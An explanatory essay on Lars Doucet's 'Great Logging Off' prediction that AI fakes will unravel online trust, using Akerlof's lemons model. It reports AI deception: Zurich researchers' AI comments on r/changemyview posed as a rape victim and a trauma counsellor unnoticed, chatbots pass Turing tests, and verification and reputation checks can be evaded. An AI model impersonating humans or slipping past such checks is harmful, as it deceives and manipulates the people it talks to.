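# Lars Doucet's essay "AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off"

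## The essay and the used-car model it borrows

*AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off* is an essay about what cheap chatbots might do to social life on the internet. Lars Doucet, a Texas-based game developer and writer on land taxation, published it on his blog, Fortress of Doors, in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He predicts that software posing as people will become so common online that some real people will retreat to private groups and verified platforms and others will leave online life altogether. He calls this the Great Logging Off. His reasoning comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), an economics paper on why good used cars are hard to sell.

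### Doucet and his essay

Doucet developed video games for 15 years before moving into housing economics and property tax policy, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Lars Doucet*. He co-founded Level Up Labs, the studio behind the 2012 game Defender's Quest, and was its lead coder when Eric Hauter interviewed him for *Continuing the Quest* (2018). He is also a prominent popularizer of Georgism, the view that governments should tax the value of land, named after the 19th-century economist Henry George. He published a book on the subject, *Land Is a Big Deal*, in 2022 and co-founded the Center for Land Economics, a nonprofit, in February 2025, according to the biographical entry *Lars Doucet*.

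The essay opens by disclosing that Hydrazine Capital, an investment fund led by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was the lead investor in Doucet's employer, Geo Land Solutions, which helped municipal tax assessors value property. In February 2023 TechCrunch reported that Altman was leading a seed round in ValueBase, a six-month-old startup in the same business with Doucet as a co-founder. (Common Ground USA's *ValueBase, backed by Sam Altman's Hydrazine, raises $1.6 million seed round* (2024) reprints the opening of that article.) ValueBase was probably Geo Land Solutions under another name. The investment gave Doucet a reason to go easy on OpenAI's product. The essay mostly warns about that product, but warning that a product is very powerful can also flatter its maker.

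Doucet argues that spammers, romance scammers and fake grassroots campaigns used to have to trade quantity against quality, because a convincing fake person took a human being's time. Chatbots remove the tradeoff, since one operator can run a thousand accounts, each with its own hobbies and posting history, and each able to answer back. He thinks people will start logging off once most of the "people" they meet online are fake. He makes seven predictions from this, ranging from the decline of big social networks to rising real estate prices, and expects some people to sink deeper into online life even as others leave it. He is "not necessarily super confident" in any one prediction. He presents the scenario as one of several possible futures, and a troubling one, but admits near the end that he has no idea whether it will happen and that it "just happens to fit together logically". He also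 lists his assumptions, which are that chatbots get cheaper, that people need human contact, and that AI will not be a perfect substitute for it.

Doucet also invited readers to bet against him on Manifold, a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay a fixed amount, say 1 unit, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A share price of 0.60 implies that the event has about a 60% chance of happening. Anyone who believes the true chance is 80% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, so the price comes to reflect what traders believe. Doucet's main market, *How many of my predictions in "Markets for Lemons...*, is on how many of the seven will have come true by the end of 2027, and it uses play money. Traders who forecast badly lose some standing but no cash, so the price is a weaker guide than it would be if they were risking large sums.

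### Akerlof's market in which nothing sells

A new car loses much of its value as soon as it leaves the showroom. Akerlof attributes this to a difference in what sellers and buyers know, rather than to the usual explanation that people enjoy owning something new. After some months of driving, an owner has a fair idea whether the car is a lemon, meaning a bad car, but a buyer cannot tell. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Good and bad cars therefore have to sell at the same price, which suits the owner of a lemon much better than the owner of a good car. Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to picture, and warned that he was not aiming at realism. The same paper applies the idea to health insurance for the elderly, hiring and rural credit in India.

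In his main example, car quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 (worthless) to 2. An owner values a car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so every car would be sold if everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money.

If buyers cannot tell the quality of a car, all cars sell at a single price p. Owners offer a car only if it is worth no more than p to them, so the cars on offer have qualities between 0 and p, with an average of p/2. A car of that average quality is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay p. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars leave the market and the average car is still worth only three quarters of the price. A price above 2 brings out every car in town, but the average car is then worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

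Buyers begin by offering 1.5, the average value of all the cars to them. At that price, owners of cars better than 1.5 stay away, and the rest are worth 1.125 on average to buyers. Buyers cut their offer to 1.125, more owners leave, and the next offer is about 0.84, then 0.63, shrinking by a quarter each time toward zero. This cycle, in which sellers of better cars leave, average quality falls and buyers offer less, is known as unraveling. The damage extends beyond the buyers who end up with a bad car, because sales that would have left both sides better off never take place. Akerlof puts the loss from these missed sales at half a unit of value per car.

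The result depends on the numbers, however. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, average quality p/2 would be worth more than p to them, and every car could sell. The whole market would also trade with Akerlof's factor of 1.5 if the worst cars were removed, so that quality ran from 1 to 2. The average car would then be worth 2.25 to a buyer, more than the 2 that the owner of the best car would want, so every car could sell even though buyers couldn't see quality. Total collapse needs some very bad cars and only a moderate gain from trade. Akerlof claimed only that it was "quite possible" for no goods to sell at any price.

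### How many lemons it takes

Doucet retells the model with two kinds of car, the lemon and the plum, his word for a good used car whose owner cannot prove its quality. As long as there are "even a few lemons" around, he writes, the market price sits slightly below what a plum is worth. Plum owners therefore start to withdraw, which raises the share of lemons and lowers the price again. This repeats until only lemons remain.

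A version with two types of car shows where this reasoning is too hasty. A plum is worth $10,000 to buyers and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to buyers and less than that to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average value to buyers of the cars on sale, so each additional percentage point of lemons lowers the price by $60.

| Lemons among the cars | What buyers will pay | What plum owners do |
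|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,700 | Sell |
| 20% | $8,800 | Sell |
| One third | $8,000 | Indifferent |
| 40% | $7,600 | Leave, after which the price drops to $4,000 |

With 5% lemons, the owner of a plum gets $300 less than buyers would pay if they could recognize it, but still $1,700 more than the car is worth to its owner. Plum owners keep selling until lemons exceed one third of the cars, and then they all leave at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the general condition in *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. The Academy's condition is that sellers of good cars leave when a good car is worth more to them than the average car is worth to buyers.

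An owner gains by selling a car at any price above what keeping it is worth to them, which can be far less than a fully informed buyer would pay. Doucet mistakenly has the seller compare the offer with the car's full value when he says that an owner who cannot get what a plum is "actually worth" might as well drive it until it dies. A few lemons lower the price, but the market unravels only if some owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that lower price.

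Doucet's version has some merit if plum owners differ from one another, as real ones do. Suppose 10 of 100 cars are lemons, and the 90 plum owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $6,000 to $10,000. Buyers first offer $9,400. Owners who want more than that leave, the average value falls, the offer falls, and a few more leave, just as Doucet describes. But the price then settles at about $9,285, with some 74 of the 90 plums still for sale. With 22 lemons in the hundred, the first steps look much the same, but the cycle continues until no plums are left. The tipping point in this example is about 21% lemons. So a cycle that has visibly begun may still stop partway, and buyers and sellers can't tell from the early departures alone whether it will.

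Later in the essay Doucet writes, more carefully, that markets for lemons are fixable and that the risk of a "death spiral" comes when enough lemons build up. This version fits the model, and it makes the question about the internet depend on how many fakes there are, how much harm an encounter with one does, and how much real people get out of staying.

### Guarantees, brands and inspections

Akerlof thought the threat of market collapse explains many of the institutions that surround trade, though he did not think most markets collapse. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad car from the buyer to the seller. If a branded product disappoints customers, they can retaliate by not buying from that company again. Chains work similarly. Akerlof says chain restaurants in the United States cluster along highways because travelers do not know the local places, while residents do and can choose something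 they like better. Licenses and diplomas certify doctors, lawyers and barbers. He also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own", a warning relevant to any scheme for vouching for people online.

A guarantee can also act as a signal of quality, because it is harder or more expensive for a bad seller to provide than for a good one. Spence developed this idea with the example of education. Employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but if studying is easier for productive people, a degree can distinguish them from the rest even when it teaches them nothing useful. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the cost of signaling must differ sufficiently between senders for this to work.

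The car prices above show what "sufficiently" means here. Suppose buyers pay $10,000 for a car with a guarantee and $4,000 for one without. A plum owner will offer the guarantee if honoring it costs less than $2,000 on average, since above that it is better to keep the car. A lemon owner gains $6,000 by offering the same guarantee, and so will hold back only if they expect repairs or refunds to cost more than that. When both conditions hold, buyers can use the guarantee to tell plums from lemons. If some trick lets lemon owners escape the bill for $1,000, they will all offer guarantees too, and buyers will learn nothing from seeing one. A signal can therefore stop working because it has become cheap to fake, even if nothing about the honest sellers has changed.

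Doucet mentions some newer remedies: the vehicle-history service CarFax, the used-car retailer CarMax and manufacturers' "certified pre-owned" schemes, along with the older practice of taking a car to one's own mechanic. CarMax and certification are modern examples of Akerlof's brands and guarantees. Histories and inspections instead reduce the asymmetry itself by giving the buyer some of the seller's knowledge. A $200 inspection is well worth buying when a plum is worth $6,000 more than a lemon, provided that the mechanic can tell them apart.

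Doucet's plum owner can also sell privately to a friend who knows and trusts him. Akerlof likewise noticed that where lenders could not judge strangers, lending depended on personal acquaintance. He cites a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay but hesitated to give it to others. Trade continues in such places, but in smaller circles and with newcomers at a disadvantage, and Doucet expects much the same of invite-only groups online.

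### What happens in real used-car markets

People buy and sell used cars all the time, including good ones, so the extreme version of the model is clearly wrong about that market. Researchers have found it harder to settle whether a milder version holds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that Eric Bond tested the theory directly in 1982, on used pickup trucks, and found no support for it. The Academy also noted that all such tests are difficult because guarantees and inspections, if they work, remove part of the effect that the researcher is looking for.

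Later results are mixed, according to the literature review in *Durables and lemons* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026). A study of Chevrolet Corvettes on eBay found no sign of the problem, but studies of Swiss used-car sales and of dealers' wholesale trade found evidence for it.

Their own, much larger study uses Danish registers from 1992 to 2009 that link every car in the country to its owner's income and wealth. They estimate a "lemons penalty", the amount by which hidden information lowers the price of a car that a household sells to a dealer. For a car sold after one year, the penalty is 12% of the original price, on top of 19% for ordinary depreciation. On a $30,000 car, that is a $3,600 penalty and $5,700 in depreciation. The penalty falls to 6% after two years, and Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026) put it near zero after eight or nine years in *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?*, a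 short summary of the study.

Blundell and colleagues infer this penalty indirectly, by fitting a model of household decisions to data that include how long people keep their cars. The model assumes that all trade goes through dealers, who solve the buyers' half of the problem with short warranties. In Denmark, dealers handle more than 90% of used-car sales. As a check, they also fitted a model in which everyone can see a car's quality and selling only carries a fixed cost. That model predicted that households would respond to a loss of income by trading down to a cheaper car far more often than Danish households did, which favors the version with hidden information.

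The lemons problem in Denmark reduces the number of sales and makes people keep their cars longer, but the market does not unravel, for which the authors give two reasons. Some owners want a new car enough to accept the penalty. Others lose income and need cash, so they sell their car whether it is good or bad. Because losing income is unrelated to the car's condition, these forced sales keep plums on the market and hold the price up. The penalty shrinks when incomes become less certain, since more owners of good cars then have to sell. Doucet's plum owners leave because the price is their only reason for being in the market, whereas many Danish sellers also wanted a new car or needed cash.

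## How fake people could drive out real ones online

### From selling cars to answering strangers

Doucet compares communication to a used-car market in which the person who makes contact is the seller and the person who answers is the buyer, who gives up time instead of money. He gives the example of the telephone, which he always answered in the early 1990s because about 90% of callers were real people whom someone in his family knew. He asks readers when they last answered an unexpected call from an unknown number. An honest stranger who calls today is like a plum, or good used car, because the caller can't prove good faith until the other person picks up.

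In Akerlof's model, buyers who suspect a car is a lemon offer less money for it, which lowers the price. A person whose phone rings can mostly just answer or ignore it, so suspicion of fakes online lowers the chance of getting a reply instead.

Doucet expects the problem to spread beyond phones now that people can no longer spot mass messages by their repetition. In one of his scenarios, sock puppets (accounts that one operator runs under many names) post for months about knitting or trout fishing. They also share an interest in geopolitics, and one day they all take the same side. In another, large numbers of commenters adapt their behavior to stay just inside a forum's rules. He also imagines online games full of superhuman cheaters, but this fits the model less well because cheating spoils the game whether or not the cheater is a person.

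Doucet's dating example fits the market for lemons best. Men on dating apps meet so many fake women created to get their money that they become dismissive and hostile toward every woman who shows interest. Real women, the plums in this market, get worse treatment because men cannot tell them from the fakes, and some of these women will give up on the apps.

### When answering stops being worthwhile

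Suppose a conversation with a real stranger is worth 5 points to the person who answers, a conversation with a fake one does 10 points of harm, and answering either one takes time and attention worth 1 point. If a share f of strangers are fake, the average gain from answering is 5(1 − f) − 10f − 1, or 4 − 15f, which is negative once f passes 4/15, about 27%. More generally, people stop answering when the share of fakes exceeds (value of a real contact − value of the time and attention spent answering) / (value of a real contact + harm from a fake).

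| Situation | Real contact is worth | Fake does harm of | Answering costs | People stop answering above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5 | 10 | 1 | 27% fakes |
| Fakes only waste time | 5 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Real strangers are barely worth meeting | 2 | 10 | 1 | 8% |
| Real strangers matter a great deal | 50 | 10 | 1 | 82% |

Doucet imagines a majority of fakes, but in the basic example a little over a quarter is enough to drive real people away, and a much smaller share is enough where strangers have little to offer. People will put up with a majority of fakes when a real contact is valuable, as for a business waiting for customers to call. The internet therefore has no single tipping point, and people would probably give up on some kinds of contact long before others.

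### Why the fakes stay

When fewer people reply, real senders have less reason to write. Suppose writing to a stranger takes effort worth $1 and a reply is worth $5. The sender needs at least one reply for every five messages to break even. A scammer who pays three cents for each automated chat and makes an average of $1 per reply needs only three replies per hundred. If the reply rate falls from 30% to 15%, the real people leave and the scammer carries on. Similarly, a falling price in the car market drives out good cars first because lemons are worth so little to their owners.

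In December 2022, Doucet had heard that a ChatGPT conversation cost "a few cents". At three cents each, a million chats would cost $30,000. A person typing one message a minute would need more than eight working years to send a million, so the machine was already far cheaper than labor. Prices have fallen a long way since. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of generating a book of fiction at close to zero, and an 80,000-word novel contains as much text as 1,600 messages of 50 words. At a hundredth of Doucet's figure, a million chats would cost $300, and the scammer would break even at three replies per ten thousand.

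Fakes also differ from lemons in that operators can make more of them at will. In the basic example, with 75 real senders and 25 fakes, the share of fakes is 25%, just below the threshold at which people stop answering. The share would cross that threshold if seven real people left or if operators added three fakes.

But real people have other reasons to post. Many write for friends or for pleasure and would keep posting without replies from strangers, much as Danish owners sold good cars because they needed the cash. These motives slow the cycle and may stop it.

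### Telling people from machines

All this assumes that people cannot spot a fake before they have spent time on it. In the standard experiment, a three-party Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at once and then picks the person. Judges who cannot tell the difference pick the machine half the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such tests with nearly 500 participants, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it the persona of an introverted young person familiar with internet slang, and 36% of the time when they gave it no persona. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked the newer GPT-5 59% of the time in a repeat with 15-minute conversations instead of five-minute ones.

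Bergen took the gap between 73% and 36% to mean that the models could seem human but were less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment in Finland suggests that this no longer limits them much. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona instructions, adding only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. They expected Finnish judges to identify the machine, since models see relatively little Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took slang as a sign of a person. Probing for known chatbot weaknesses seemed to work better, though the sample is small.

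However, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges with no time limit identified GPT-4 Turbo as a machine 97% of the time, and attributes this to the longer conversations. That model is old, though, and the Finnish games also had no time limit, running for 30 to 100 minutes.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) found that software was better than people at telling humans from machines. It reused 557 pairs of conversations from the Jones and Bergen tests. The original judges had picked the human in 55% of the pairs, and in only 40% when the machine had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right on 89% of the pairs. Its accuracy was 77% when it classified one conversation at a time, which is closer to what someone who gets an unexpected message faces.

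Whether a market unravels can depend on how accurately people detect fakes. Suppose 40% of strangers are fake and people answer only those who seem real. If their guesses are right 55% of the time for both kinds, 35% of the strangers they answer are still fake, which is above the decision rule's 27% threshold, and they turn away almost half of the real ones. With a tool that is right 77% of the time, the share of fakes falls to 17% and answering is worthwhile again. However, GPTZero's score was measured on older models, in conversations where the judge was trying to expose the machine.

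Speech is still harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. That gives phone calls some protection, but people still have to answer a call before they can judge the voice.

Doucet expects people to fall back on those they already know, so it also matters whether a machine can pass as a particular friend. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had it chat with 20 of his friends and colleagues. They picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds. They could have done this by guessing, but the test was too small to show that they couldn't tell the difference. The rules also discouraged questions that real friends can ask, such as what one had given the other for a birthday.

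### The experiment on r/changemyview

Judges in a Turing test know that a machine is present, but people on a forum usually have no reason to suspect one. A University of Zurich team tested that situation, without permission, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of almost four million members who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analyzed the comments that the moderators later released. In 43% of those comments, the account falsely claimed an identity or experience of its own. The personas included a rape victim and a trauma counselor (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

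Members who change their minds award the commenter a mark called a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the experimenters' own summary, reports that AI comments earned a delta 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the model's setup, compared with 3% for comments by people. It also reports that no user voiced a suspicion that the AI comments were written by AI.

There is reason for some caution about the persuasion figures. The team dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061, and the university said it would not publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The claim that nobody noticed matters more here, and the moderators' surprise when the team told them about the experiment in March 2025 supports it. Reddit's software may have been better at detecting the accounts,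 since its spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34, according to a repost of a news story, *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

The experiment shows that invented people can pass as real on a busy forum, but it falls short of Doucet's sock-puppet scenario. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so human labor still limited the volume. The 1,532 comments in the released archive are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts rarely appeared in the same one, let alone faked a consensus.

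Coordinated networks, or swarms, exist in some form. The Zurich team cites a 2024 study by Kaicheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of a malicious botnet that ran on AI. Jaidka and Ahmed mention threat reports on covert campaigns that used AI to generate comments and fake personas, including some that failed to gain traction. Doucet opened a Manifold question on whether "highly sophisticated" swarms of aged AI accounts would appear before the end of 2025. Betting closed at 85% with 72 traders, but a June 2026 listing of Doucet's questions showed that nobody had yet ruled on the answer. The 85% is weak evidence that such swarms have arrived, because the traders were predicting the ruling with no money at stake and much depends on what counts as sophisticated.

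### How common fakes are

Figures for the share of the internet that is "bots" can measure different things. Bot traffic means automated requests to websites, including those from search-engine crawlers, which don't interact with people. Counts of bot accounts include dormant accounts and openly automated ones, such as those that post the weather. Counts of machine-written pages can include work by real people who use chatbots, such as novelists. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the text was AI-written in 20% of the 14,419 self-published novels they checked, none of which disclosed it.

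The decision rule depends on the share of fakes among the strangers who approach a given person, which none of these figures measures. A few accounts can make up a large share of those strangers if their operator writes to everyone. The Zurich accounts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the forum's members but still reached some 1,500 discussions.

People also act on the share of fakes they believe exists, which may be far from the true share. One commenter on Retraction Watch's story described a small Reddit group for a 15-year-old video game, and said they knew its members well and had no doubt they were human. Another replied that Reddit was "basically 95% bots at this point". Someone who believes that has reason to stop answering strangers, even if the true share is 5%.

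### What happened to honest sellers

The best evidence that AI-generated text can hurt honest people comes from hiring. On Freelancer.com, freelancers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from 2021 to mid-2024, and used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. By 2024, it helped only as much as cutting the price by about $15. Proposals used to be informative because a good one took time to write, and applicants who took the time were more likely to do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less time.

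Spence's theory predicts this kind of lost signal. To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight, however, and the applicants were all real people.

The number of applicants grew from 92,000 to 134,000, even though applications per job rose from 29 to 63 and the chance that any one application would succeed fell by more than half. Worse odds alone did not drive people away, perhaps because they needed the work and could now apply with little effort.

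Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace for stock images that began to accept AI-made pictures in December 2022. The site kept them out of some categories for legal reasons, which gave the researchers a comparison group. In the categories that opened, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and total sales by 39%, while sellers who did not use AI left at a rate of about 23%. They left because of ordinary competition rather than the process Doucet describes. The site required labels on AI images and charged the same for every picture, so buyers knew what they were getting and often preferred the AI images. The quality of images from traditional sellers who stayed went up, which suggests that the weaker sellers had left, whereas in a market for lemons the best sellers leave first.

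Self-published novels are a closer test, because readers cannot see which ones AI wrote. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books published in 2023 with those published in 2025 and found that, for books without AI text, average revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres. The number of titles on sale grew about twice as fast as total revenue, which is enough to explain a fall in revenue per title even if readers' trust did not decline. Human-written books also made up 63% of titles but earned 73% of revenue, so readers were finding some way to sort the books.

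Honest sellers can also start using AI themselves instead of leaving. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where AI content is free to make and impossible to detect, and finds that most creators switch to it. On a social network, this would mean that real people still run the accounts but AI writes their messages, a case that Doucet's division into real and fake people does not cover.

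### Whether readers care

Fakes are lemons only if people would rather avoid them, and some readers may not care who wrote what they read. One commenter on the Zurich experiment asked why it mattered, since the words had their effect and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. The deltas support this somewhat, since many members valued an argument from a person who did not exist. If people value a fake contact more than the time it takes to answer, they will keep answering however many contacts are fake.

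That defense works for an argument that stands on its own, but less well for comments that relied on an invented life. A trauma counselor's account of working with victims loses its value as evidence if the counselor never existed. Another commenter wrote that they changed their mind online only when they felt they were talking to a person, and that they would become impossible to persuade if AI accounts were common.

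Readers may also care more about the motive behind a message than about whether a machine wrote it. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that they were chatting with an AI did not make them more alert to persuasion. Adding that the AI was trying to persuade them did make them more alert, and it lowered persuasion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the AI label alone. Readers might therefore welcome an honest chatbot but object to a hidden campaign. Dating is different because people are looking for a partner, so even a charming fake that never asks for money wastes their time.

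## Ways to show that someone online is human

Doucet suggests a few ways to keep fakes away but doesn't develop them into a detailed plan. His second prediction is that people will especially value accounts "verified" as human. To find them, people can move to invite-only groups where everyone already knows each other, or to big platforms whose owners vet the users. He also briefly mentions charging one cent per email, which an ordinary user would hardly notice but which might deter someone from sending a million. His used-car examples suggest that reputation could help too, since a vehicle history is a record of past conduct, but he never applies the idea to people.

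If these checks work, it is because they are harder for a fake to pass than for a real person, just as a guarantee costs the seller of a bad car more than the seller of a good one. Doucet's operator with a thousand accounts has to pass the same check a thousand times or find an easy way around it.

### Passports, face scans and age checks

A platform that asks for a passport or driver's license checks that the document exists and sometimes that a live face matches the photo. This takes an honest user a few minutes, but it also gives the platform a record linking their posts to their legal name, which is a serious drawback for anyone who writes about an illness, an employer or a government. Someone running a thousand fake accounts needs a thousand documents, but these can be stolen, borrowed or forged, and forgery gets easier as image and video software improves.

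Doucet expected platforms to turn reflexively to identity checks. He imagined them demanding everyone's passport "for your own safety of course", with powerful states eager to help. He thought that people who disliked the surveillance would retreat to private groups.

Reddit took a milder approach in March 2026, when it announced that accounts with signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting, would have to show that a person was behind them or face restrictions. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the checks would "not apply to most users", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The checks use Face ID and passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that the owner of a phone or security device unlocks with a face, fingerprint or code. Huffman wanted to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person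 is", as Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes him. Users may resist even this. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that he did not know how to sell face-scanning to redditors, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*.

Unlocking a passkey shows that someone was holding the device at that moment, but not who writes the posts or how many accounts that person runs. If each check took ten seconds, one employee could verify a thousand accounts in under three hours, unless Reddit noticed the same device being used repeatedly. New accounts are evidently easy to create, since Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026).

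Reddit may also have to ask some users for government ID to comply with age-verification rules in Britain, Australia and some US states, though it says it would rather use other methods. Doucet predicted document checks but did not mention child safety, which is the reason for them on Reddit. An age check shows that an adult was present once, and the same adult could pass it for many accounts, so it does less to keep out software than a bot check must. A bot check, however, can let a 12-year-old in. The loss of privacy may be much the same with either check, because the platform would hold the same passport scan whatever its reason for asking.

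In October 2026, Reddit announced a plan to make people log in before they can read anything. Huffman wanted to reduce automated traffic and unauthorized copying of Reddit's data, and to target advertising better, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). He said of users' identities, "Honestly, we don't want to know".

### Proof of personhood

A proof of personhood is meant to keep out fakes without collecting names. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives them a digital credential, often called a personhood credential. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. A good scheme also gives each person one fixed pseudonym per site, so that a site can limit everyone to a single account but two sites cannot tell that they share a user.

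World ID is the best-known attempt. It comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a company Altman co-founded, so he has a stake in both a leading chatbot and a product for telling people from chatbots. People enroll by looking into an orb that scans the iris. In its April 2026 release on Business Wire, World says the system lets people prove they are "a real, unique human" without revealing who they are, and that people had used it more than 450 million times.

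However, counting uses of a credential can make adoption look wider than it is, because one person can use it hundreds of times. World had enrolled about 17.9 million people, of whom only 1.1 million were in North America, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman’s World expanded its human verification platform with new integrations* (2026). That is fewer than one in 300 North Americans. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) also reports that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. The company has been looking for customers elsewhere. Tinder, which had offered the check in Japan, extended it to the United States in April as an optional badge, and Zoom planned to add it to video calls, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). World launched tools for banks in October, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof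 of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

An optional badge can become compulsory in practice. Suppose a dating app has 800 real users and 200 fakes, and no fake can get a badge. Under the basic decision rule, people stop answering profiles without badges when more than 27% of them are fake. If 1% of the real users have badges, fakes make up 20% of the profiles without them, and those profiles still get replies. If 80% of the real users have badges, 56% of the profiles without them are fake, and nobody answers them. Replies stop once about 31% of real users have badges. A real person who objects to iris scans is then like the plum owner who cannot prove what the car is worth. At World's present size in North America, this is a long way off.

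The main weakness is that a credential proves somebody passed a check, but that person may not be the one typing. People who need money could enroll and rent out their credentials. At $5 a month each, a thousand accounts would cost an operator $5,000 a month, enough to stop a lot of ordinary spam but not a lucrative scam. Rented credentials are still harder to replace than email accounts, because once a site bans a person's pseudonym, that person cannot get another one there.

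World's product is designed to let people lend their verified status to software in some cases. Its partners Okta and Vercel use the system to confirm that a human approved the actions of an AI agent, which is software that acts on someone's behalf. A bank can use this to confirm that a real customer approved a payment, but it is less useful to someone on a dating app who wants to know whether a person wrote a message.

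### Reputation

A reputation system checks what an account has done before. Established users don't have to do anything extra, but newcomers have no record to check. The system is an obvious extension of Doucet's vehicle-history example, but his sock-puppet example shows how it fails, since a chatbot can build up plausible records for a thousand accounts at once.

Operators can also buy a reputation. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller's price of two cents per Reddit upvote, and estimates that raising a planted post's upvotes to the range that chatbots tend to quote costs about 40 cents. The advertised price is weak evidence because the votes may not survive Reddit's filters, but it suggests that apparent approval from twenty strangers is a very poor signal.

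An account's operator can escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name, whereas a used car's history stays with it. A bad reputation therefore hurts the operator only if replacing the account is difficult, and that requires one of the other checks.

### What a one-cent charge would do

Doucet takes his idea of charging one cent per email from the history of proof of work. Before cryptocurrencies adopted it, proof of work was a method for preventing spam, in which a sender's computer had to solve a small puzzle before a message went out. Charging for messages doesn't require judging who is human, but it works only if people running fake accounts earn less from a message than they pay to send it.

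In the earlier example, a real sender spends $1 of effort per message and values a reply at $5, while a scammer makes $1 per reply and pays as little as 0.03 cents per chat. The table shows how many replies each needs to break even once there is a charge.

| Charge per message | Real sender needs | Scammer needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 replies per 100 | 3 replies per 10,000 |
| 1 cent | About 20 per 100 | About 1 per 100 |
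| 10 cents | 22 per 100 | 10 per 100 |
| 25 cents | 25 per 100 | 25 per 100 |

Charging one cent per message raises a scammer's cost of sending a million messages from $300 to $10,300 and barely affects real senders. But if the reply rate falls to 15%, real senders will have given up, while the scammer still makes about 14 cents per message. The charge must exceed 25 cents for a falling reply rate to drive out the scammer before real senders. At that price, someone who sends 20 messages a day would pay more than $1,800 a year, although a system could exempt messages to existing contacts.

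If a scammer makes more than $5 per reply, a reply is worth more to the scammer than to a real sender, so any charge high enough to stop the scammer would stop real senders first. This is probably true of romance scams. Charges work better against bulk advertising, where each message earns a fraction of a cent.

### Digg's eight weeks

Digg, a site where users post links and vote them up or down, was popular in the 2000s and then collapsed. Its founder, Kevin Rose, relaunched it with Ohanian, and it opened to the public on January 14, 2026. *Digg is back, and it wants to fix the trust problem* describes the pitch that the internet's lack of trust had become the main problem for a site like this to solve. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports that the site went offline two months after it opened.

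Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that within hours of the launch, spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "None of it was enough". Mezzell argued that a community site has lost its foundation when its votes and comments cannot be trusted.

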